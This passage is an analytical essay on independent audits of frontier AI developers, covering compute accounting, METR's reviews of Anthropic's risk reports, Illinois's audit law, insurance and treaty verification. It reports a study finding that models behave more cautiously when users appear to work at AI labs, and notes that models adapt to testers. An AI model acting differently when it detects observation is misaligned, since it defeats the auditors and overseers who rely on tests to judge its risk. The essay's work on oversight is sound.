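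With AI, something similar can happen even if nobody at the company cheats. In *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, Krywko describes an August 2026 study in which Transluce, a nonprofit AI lab, gave models the same tasks but varied the apparent identity of the user. The average effects were small, but the models tended to answer more cautiously and reason at greater length with users who appeared to work at AI labs. Older models sometimes revealed in their written reasoning that they had recognised the user, but newer ones no longer do. An auditor working on a developer's own equipment might therefore see a slightly more careful model than the public gets.

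Hardware use is harder to disguise, since a large training run occupies many chips for weeks. In *compute accounting*, an auditor works out how much computing a company's chips could have done, subtracts every recorded use, and asks about the rest. For example, a company with 100,000 chips could supply 9 million chip-days of computing over 90 days. If the records account for 8.7 million, a hidden run could have used at most 300,000, equivalent to 10,000 chips for a month.

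That limit holds only if the auditor knows about every chip, including rented ones, and if the records are true. A company could log secret training as ordinary customer use. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that compute accounting is technically difficult and that auditors at the lower levels will probably have to accept the figures without checking them.

A *zero-knowledge proof* is a mathematical way to prove that a statement is true without revealing the data behind it. A developer might publish a short digital fingerprint that fixes the contents of its training logs, then prove that the logs add up to the total it declared. The auditor would learn nothing else about how the developer trained its models. But the proof would cover only those logs, so it wouldn't reveal a data centre that the developer had left out. Proofs about very large computations have also taken a lot of computing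 power to produce.

Employees may know about activity that is missing from the logs. For AAL-4, Brundage and colleagues propose rewards for whistleblowers who report theft or unaccounted-for computing power. A big secret run would involve many people, any of whom could claim the reward. The reward would have to be large, though, because some employees own shares that could lose far more value than a small reward would cover if the company were caught.

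### Seeing enough while keeping secrets safe

Each higher level gives auditors more information that a rival or a foreign spy would like to steal. Brundage and colleagues propose a practice used in mergers, where a small team studies sensitive files in a controlled environment. For model tests, they want an environment that prevents auditors from leaking the company's secrets and the company from watching or influencing the tests. If a company refuses access without a good reason, auditors should count the refusal against it.

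Giving auditors more documents doesn't necessarily help. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko that giving an auditor a million documents achieves no more than giving none, and that auditors mainly need access to people. There can be far more than a million documents to search. After finding the fourth break-in, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts and used Claude to review the 9.2 million that a first scan had flagged. An outside auditor would also need AI help with a search that size, perhaps from the model under investigation.

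Access to employees can make auditors less independent. Chiodo expects auditors who share an office and Friday drinks with employees to find it harder to criticise them, and the law professor Lilian Edwards calls the arrangement a recipe for "cultural capture". *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) concludes that METR is not. It quotes METR's own disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and adds that Anthropic can withdraw METR's authority at any time. AVERI's higher levels partly address this by adding more auditors and outside funding, but the October arrangement depends on Anthropic's goodwill.

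Boero (2026) reports in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* that Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes under that arrangement, but can still require some redactions. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR had high-level access to study how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR could share its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that this evidence could help other developers move faster.

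METR was allowed to disclose that the redactions mattered and to describe some of the missing evidence in general terms, which is close to the arrangement AVERI wants. But METR also acknowledges that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so readers have to trust its judgement as well as its honesty. Compute accounting will have the same problem, because Anthropic describes information about computing power and training as commercially sensitive.

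### What METR learned from the private risk report

Narrower access also changed what METR concluded. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed part of the August report for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They based the review solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report and describe their work as "relatively lightweight". Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it but did neither, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions when Anthropic checked the review before publication.

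Anthropic had argued that its models were unlikely to have strong hidden abilities, that severe misalignment affecting their behaviour everywhere was very unlikely to have gone unnoticed, and that its safeguards would probably limit much of any harm. It rated the overall risk as low. Jurkovic and colleagues thought this rating was probably right, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They put less weight on Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and they were not confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk.

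Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version led Jurkovic and colleagues to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. An expert who read only the public version could therefore have been too optimistic, regardless of their level of expertise. This supports AVERI's view that auditors need to see secrets. But reviewers who read only a company's own account can't find problems that the company left out of both the public and confidential versions, either deliberately or because it didn't know about them.

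METR's reviews of another section, on the risk of AI automating research, show what further evidence can add. In May, METR (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the risk from its models up to Claude Opus 4.6 was very low, but found Anthropic's evidence inadequate. Anthropic had relied partly on a small staff survey and had counted one missing answer as negative. METR would probably have rejected the conclusion based on the report alone, but agreed because of later evidence, including its own tests of the model.

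By November METR had much deeper access. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that the risk was low, but thought Anthropic's models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold by 15 July. That judgement drew on extensive private data, whereas METR had caught the earlier survey mistake by reading carefully. Neither review tested whether METR could catch a company that was trying to deceive it.

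### Can auditors keep up?

In September 2026, Krywko reported a more basic objection, that AI systems are evolving faster than the methods for evaluating them. Audits also take time. Anthropic's August report described its models as of 15 July, and METR's misalignment review appeared 97 days later. METR agreed that the risk was low mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, so its agreement is little evidence of how risky more capable successors would be.

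AVERI's continuous monitoring and expiring certificates would help with audits that go out of date. For example, automated checks of the filters that were running might have caught the eleven-month classifier gap much sooner. But an expiry date doesn't help if the audit's conclusion was wrong when the auditor signed it.

Tests can fail in this way as models improve. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic's best task-based tests of automated research have saturated, meaning models now score too high for the tests to measure how much further they have advanced. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, told Krywko that the field doesn't really know how to deal with models that adapt to whoever is testing them. Chiodo wants auditors to sample a model's behaviour when it doesn't detect that it is being observed. Steinhardt is sceptical of having people review random samples, because that doesn't reveal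 new problems before they happen. AVERI's continuous monitoring has much the same weakness, because someone has to decide in advance what to look for.

There may also be too few auditors. Chiodo argues that an audit team needs a counterpart for every role in the development team, because nobody can audit work they don't understand. Six METR employees can't cover that range at Anthropic, which is also working with two other evaluators, SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture. AVERI's plan to combine specialist subcontractors under a lead auditor makes sense, but it still requires enough specialists for all the audits.

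The objection is weaker against audits of the organisation. Rules about who can stop a release, who can copy the model weights and how soon staff must report an incident usually change more slowly than models do, and auditors in other industries have long experience checking such rules. When auditing the models themselves, an honest auditor can sometimes say only that the risk looks low but that the available tests might not reveal a higher one. Customers and regulators can still use that conclusion, as long as the auditor states the limits of the tests as prominently as the apparent low risk.

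## How buyers, insurers, governments and treaties would use audits

A hospital that wants to buy an AI system usually can't tell which developers have been careful. They all publish reassuring reports, so the hospital has little reason to pay extra for safety work it can't see. Careful developers then spend more than careless ones without winning any business for it. Economists call this a "market for lemons", after George Akerlof's 1970 paper on used cars, in which owners of good cars stop selling because buyers will pay only an average price.

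An audit can separate careful developers from careless ones if passing is much cheaper for the careful ones. If, for illustration, an audit costs $1 million and passing brings in contracts worth $5 million in profit, a careful developer gains $4 million. A careless developer would need another $10 million of repairs to pass honestly, so it would lose $6 million and is better off not seeking an audit. The lack of a certificate would therefore give buyers some evidence that a developer is careless.

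This stops working if the auditor is lax. If a careless developer can pass without fixing its problems with probability *p*, it gains on average $5 million × *p* minus the $1 million fee, which is positive whenever *p* is above 20%. If ten careful and ten careless developers apply and *p* is just over 20%, about 12 pass and 10 of them deserve to, so the certificate still helps buyers. If *p* is 80%, about 18 pass and only 10 deserve to, so a buyer who relies on the certificate does little better than one who picks at random. Buyers would then pay less for certified products, and careful developers would have less reason to apply.

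A company that chooses its own auditor needs to find only one lax firm, so the quality of the worst auditor that buyers accept matters more than the average quality. Publishing failures would help discourage careless applicants. If the careless developer also lost $5 million of existing business by failing an audit, applying would be profitable only if *p* were above 60%.

### What insurers could add

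Insurers lose money when they misjudge a risk, so they have reason to read the audit rather than just check for a certificate. Brundage wants insurance prices to reflect audits. If an insurer estimated a 2% annual chance of a $100 million claim, it would need to charge at least $2 million a year. An audit that justified halving that estimate would save the developer $1 million a year, enough to pay for the audit in the example above.

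But insurers have almost no history of severe AI accidents from which to estimate such odds. Policies also cap payouts. An insurer that owes at most $100 million has no financial reason to care whether an accident causes $200 million of damage or $200 billion, and AVERI worries most about the largest accidents.

Some insurers have asked governments to let them exclude AI risks from their policies. Brundage and colleagues want governments to settle these requests quickly "one way or the other", and to require frontier companies that win government contracts to carry insurance that explicitly covers AI. If nobody knows whether a general policy covers AI, neither the insurer nor the policyholder has much reason to work out what the risk costs.

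Desai describes a joint offering from AICPA, the American accountants' body, and the AI Underwriting Company, an insurer that helps fund AVERI. It combines a standard accountants' examination of a company's controls with quarterly technical tests of its AI agents. This looks useful for a business buying an agent, but it covers the product rather than the whole company that developed it.

AVERI doesn't expect market pressure to get every developer audited. A company that uses its best model only internally has no customers for that model who could ask for an audit. Brundage and colleagues also stress that outsiders bear many of the risks but can't inspect the systems or contest the outcomes. The victim of an AI-assisted cyberattack, for example, may never have bought anything from the developer, and so had no chance to demand an audit certificate.

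### Governments as customers

Governments can require audits as a condition of buying AI, without requiring them of every company. Brundage and colleagues recommend this for public procurement, with the strictest requirements in high-stakes areas such as health and defence. This is a reasonable middle course between a legal mandate and doing nothing, because a developer that objects can give up the contract, and a badly designed requirement is easier to change in a contract than in a law.

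OpenAI has also proposed a federal framework that includes third-party audits and a "procurement gate". The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticises the plan for presenting a sequence of obligations "with unstated prerequisites" as a list. Officials can't sensibly make an audit a condition of sale until they know which auditors qualify and what the audit must cover. If they start too early, they will probably accept whatever is cheapest and so create demand for the low-grade audits Brundage fears.

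### What state laws require

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, require large frontier developers to publish a safety framework, follow it and report serious safety incidents. The reporting deadline is normally 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York. Neither law requires an independent auditor to check whether a company is following its framework. According to *Show Your Work*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, an earlier version of New York's bill contained an audit clause, but the final law does not.

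The eight next steps in AVERI's founding paper do not include a general legal duty to be audited. AVERI went further in 2026 by endorsing two Illinois bills, HB 4705 and SB 3261. Representative Daniel Didech filed HB 4705 in January (Illinois General Assembly, *Bill Status for HB 4705*, 2026). The bill would have required audits of large frontier developers, and it also covered child protection and large chatbot providers. It went back to the House Rules Committee on 27 March.

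Illinois instead passed a different bill, SB 315, and Didech defended its audit clause. Governor JB Pritzker signed the bill on 6 July, making Illinois the third state to regulate large frontier developers and the first to require yearly independent audits (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). The law takes effect in January 2027, and the audits start in 2028.

Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* describes Illinois's audit requirements. Auditors must have demonstrated competence in frontier model safety, the auditor and developer can't have a financial interest in each other, and payment can't depend on the result. The lead auditor signs a report on whether the developer substantially complied, how well its internal controls work, and any conflicts of interest. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary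 and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the attorney general and the state emergency agency.

These are gains for AVERI, particularly the publication rule, which prevents a company from hiding a bad report. But the developer still chooses and pays the auditor, as factories did under Gujarat's old audit system.

### Three objections to a mandate

Illinois's audit requirement seems unlikely to crush small companies, which is a common worry about compulsory audits. It applies only to developers with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). Even a $600,000 fee, the top of AVERI's estimated range for a basic audit, would be about 0.12% of that revenue. Staff time and repairs would add to the bill, but a company of that size can afford them. However, a well-funded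 laboratory could build a frontier model before it earned enough revenue to face an audit.

The supply of auditors is a more serious problem. NetChoice, a trade association of technology companies, opposed the bill because it said there are "no recognized auditing standards, certified auditors or established methodologies" for the audits. Its *Testimony in Opposition to Illinois SB 315* (2026) adds that companies could face penalties of up to $3 million for failing to do something NetChoice considers impossible. Didech told Capitol News Illinois that legislators had looked into this and were satisfied that small specialist firms and the big accounting firms could do the audits.

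CPA Practice Advisor's *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?* notes that auditors of AI developers have no licence or registry, and no board can discipline them. Accounting firms know how to check an organisation against written controls but lack experience with frontier models. Specialist evaluators have that experience, but they mostly test models and often have research relationships with the developers. The column treats those relationships as the one thing the Illinois statute forbids. That may be too strong, because the statute bars financial interests and some research partnerships involve no money.

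Politics further limits which organisations could serve as auditors. Curi (2026), in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, reports that critics have attacked some evaluators for close ties to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that has funded much of the work on AI risk. An auditor needs to be trusted both by people who dislike the AI companies and by people who dislike the companies' critics, and few existing organisations are.

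The NYU Stern Center answers that developers and auditors have until 2028 to prepare, and that a guaranteed market will draw in auditors and encourage them to develop standards. That is plausible, since few firms would train a team for audits nobody had to buy. But a deadline creates demand whether or not good auditors have appeared by then, and Illinois has no equivalent of AVERI's proposed overseer to stop bad ones from meeting that demand. Congress might address part of this problem. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), a discussion draft from June, includes a subtitle on independent verification, and DLA Piper (2026) describes a federal draft that would rely on licensed verifiers.

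The most fundamental of the three objections is that auditors have little of substance to audit against. According to the NYU Stern Center, SB 315 requires them to check only whether a developer follows its own published framework, not whether its safeguards are adequate. This makes the audit feasible by 2028, which partly answers NetChoice, but a developer with a weak or vague framework can pass, as it could in the compliance reviews that GovAI researchers proposed. The center therefore wants companies to publish concrete frameworks.

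Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, would deal with this by having the federal government set binding standards for each developer's framework. Its *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026) calls those standards the "keystone" of its plan and would add checks once they exist, which seems the right order. Illinois has started with audits, which will be much more useful if somebody later sets a minimum for what the frameworks must contain.

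### Europe, the White House accord and Amodei's plan

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI gives developers a voluntary way to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its requirements are more substantive than those in the American state laws. *AI Audits*, a memo comparing the Code with American state bills, says that a developer's report on a model is meant to draw on independent evaluations and security reviews. The memo suggests using the same report to satisfy several jurisdictions, which would spare auditors a lot of duplicated work.

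But the Code lets a developer go without outside evaluators if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if the developer looked early and found nobody qualified. The second exception is sensible while evaluators are scarce, though it means the shortage weakens the rule. Brundage worries that the Code could burden companies with paperwork that "misses the mark of risk management".

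In the United States, the White House accord of 29 September 2026 covers the most powerful companies but requires the least of them. Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, SpaceX and Nvidia signed it, but Microsoft and Amazon did not. According to the text quoted in Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety Accord* (2026), each company will "partner with an independent external auditor or evaluator" to assess whether its controls are "operating as intended". Each company decides how its controls are intended to operate, so the audit has the same weakness as the Illinois one. The auditors report to an independent committee of the company's board.

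Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that the accord creates no new legal duties. President Trump called it morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves. Stan adds that the companies have promised to hire auditors by 31 December, but there is no deadline for the auditors to finish. A company could therefore keep its promise by signing a contract on that date.

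In his November 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a law that would require risk assessments and outside testing, place evaluators inside the laboratories, and let the government block risky training. Outside evaluators at Anthropic currently depend on the company's permission, and Aswad (2026), in *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations*, asks whether that approach will create meaningful oversight. A legal right of entry would address much of this concern, and the power to block training would let the government act on an alarming finding.

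### Do audits change what companies do?

Miranda Bogen, of the Center for Democracy and Technology, and Nick Diakopoulos, a professor at Northwestern University, object that audits produce information but not consequences. AVERI accepts this premise, since its strategy pairs evidence with incentives, but it is unclear whether those incentives will arrive.

The consequences for developers look weak so far. The accord has no penalties. In Illinois, a single $3 million fine would cost a developer less than the $10 million repair in the earlier example. Publication could hurt the developer more than the fine if large customers left, but customers will see only a summary and a redacted report, and so will the attorney general unless the state obtains the full version. A regulator that punished polluters backed the Gujarat audits, and it would be optimistic to expect similar results from AI audits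 without one.

Audit findings can influence a company even when they carry no penalty. A board may act on a problem once an outsider has put it in writing, partly because directors would find it hard to claim later that they didn't know. This works best on companies that already want to be careful, but AVERI's case depends on audits also influencing companies that don't.

### Rivals who won't open their laboratories

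Brundage hopes that audits can help reduce the worst risks of an AI arms race. Suppose the United States and China agreed to use specific safeguards whenever they trained models above a certain size. Each would want proof that the other was complying, but neither would let the other's inspectors into its best laboratories, where they might learn how to build a better model. Auditors whom both sides trusted could examine the secret material and report only whether each side had complied.

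Such auditors would need *treaty-grade verification*, which means checks strong enough to rely on even if the audited party takes every chance to cheat. That party could be a government, with the power to hide a data centre or threaten an engineer who talks. Verification this strong requires AVERI's highest assurance level, which is not yet feasible. The first agreements would therefore have to cover things that are hard to hide, such as very large training runs, and leave subtler questions about a model's behaviour for later.

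It's also unclear who the trusted auditors would be. An American nonprofit whose staff have friends at American AI companies would not look neutral to the Chinese government. A joint team might look neutral if both governments chose its members and inspected its equipment, but China has few independent testers for severe risks to recruit. Chinese regulators do review public chatbots before release, but mainly for prohibited content, which takes different skills from testing for severe risks.

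Chinese law adds another obstacle. The Data Security Law of 2021 bars organisations from giving data stored in China to foreign courts or law-enforcement agencies without official approval, and other rules restrict the export of data that the state considers important. Auditors could work inside China and take out only their conclusions, but they would still need the government's consent.

Financial auditing offers a precedent. For more than a decade, China kept the PCAOB's inspectors from properly examining the audits of Chinese companies listed in New York. In 2020 Congress threatened to remove those companies from American exchanges, and in 2022 the two governments reached a deal that let the inspectors work in Hong Kong. So China can accept foreign scrutiny of sensitive records, at least when refusing would be expensive. But a Chinese AI developer that doesn't need American investors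 has less to lose by refusing. China's securities regulator also described the deal as reciprocal, letting each side inspect audit firms in the other's territory with the other's help. An AI agreement would almost certainly have to be reciprocal too.

The two sides would also have to agree on what they were verifying. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds that countries, and even American states, disagree on key definitions and on which developers the rules should cover.

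AVERI's framework also mostly leaves out models with downloadable weights, which is how leading Chinese developers have released many of their models. Once the weights are public, anyone can run the model privately and retrain it to remove its safeguards. Withdrawing a certificate then has no effect, and no auditor can monitor every copy. Before release, an auditor could still test the model with its safeguards removed and advise against publishing it. Limits on training would still work too, because they apply before the weights are released.
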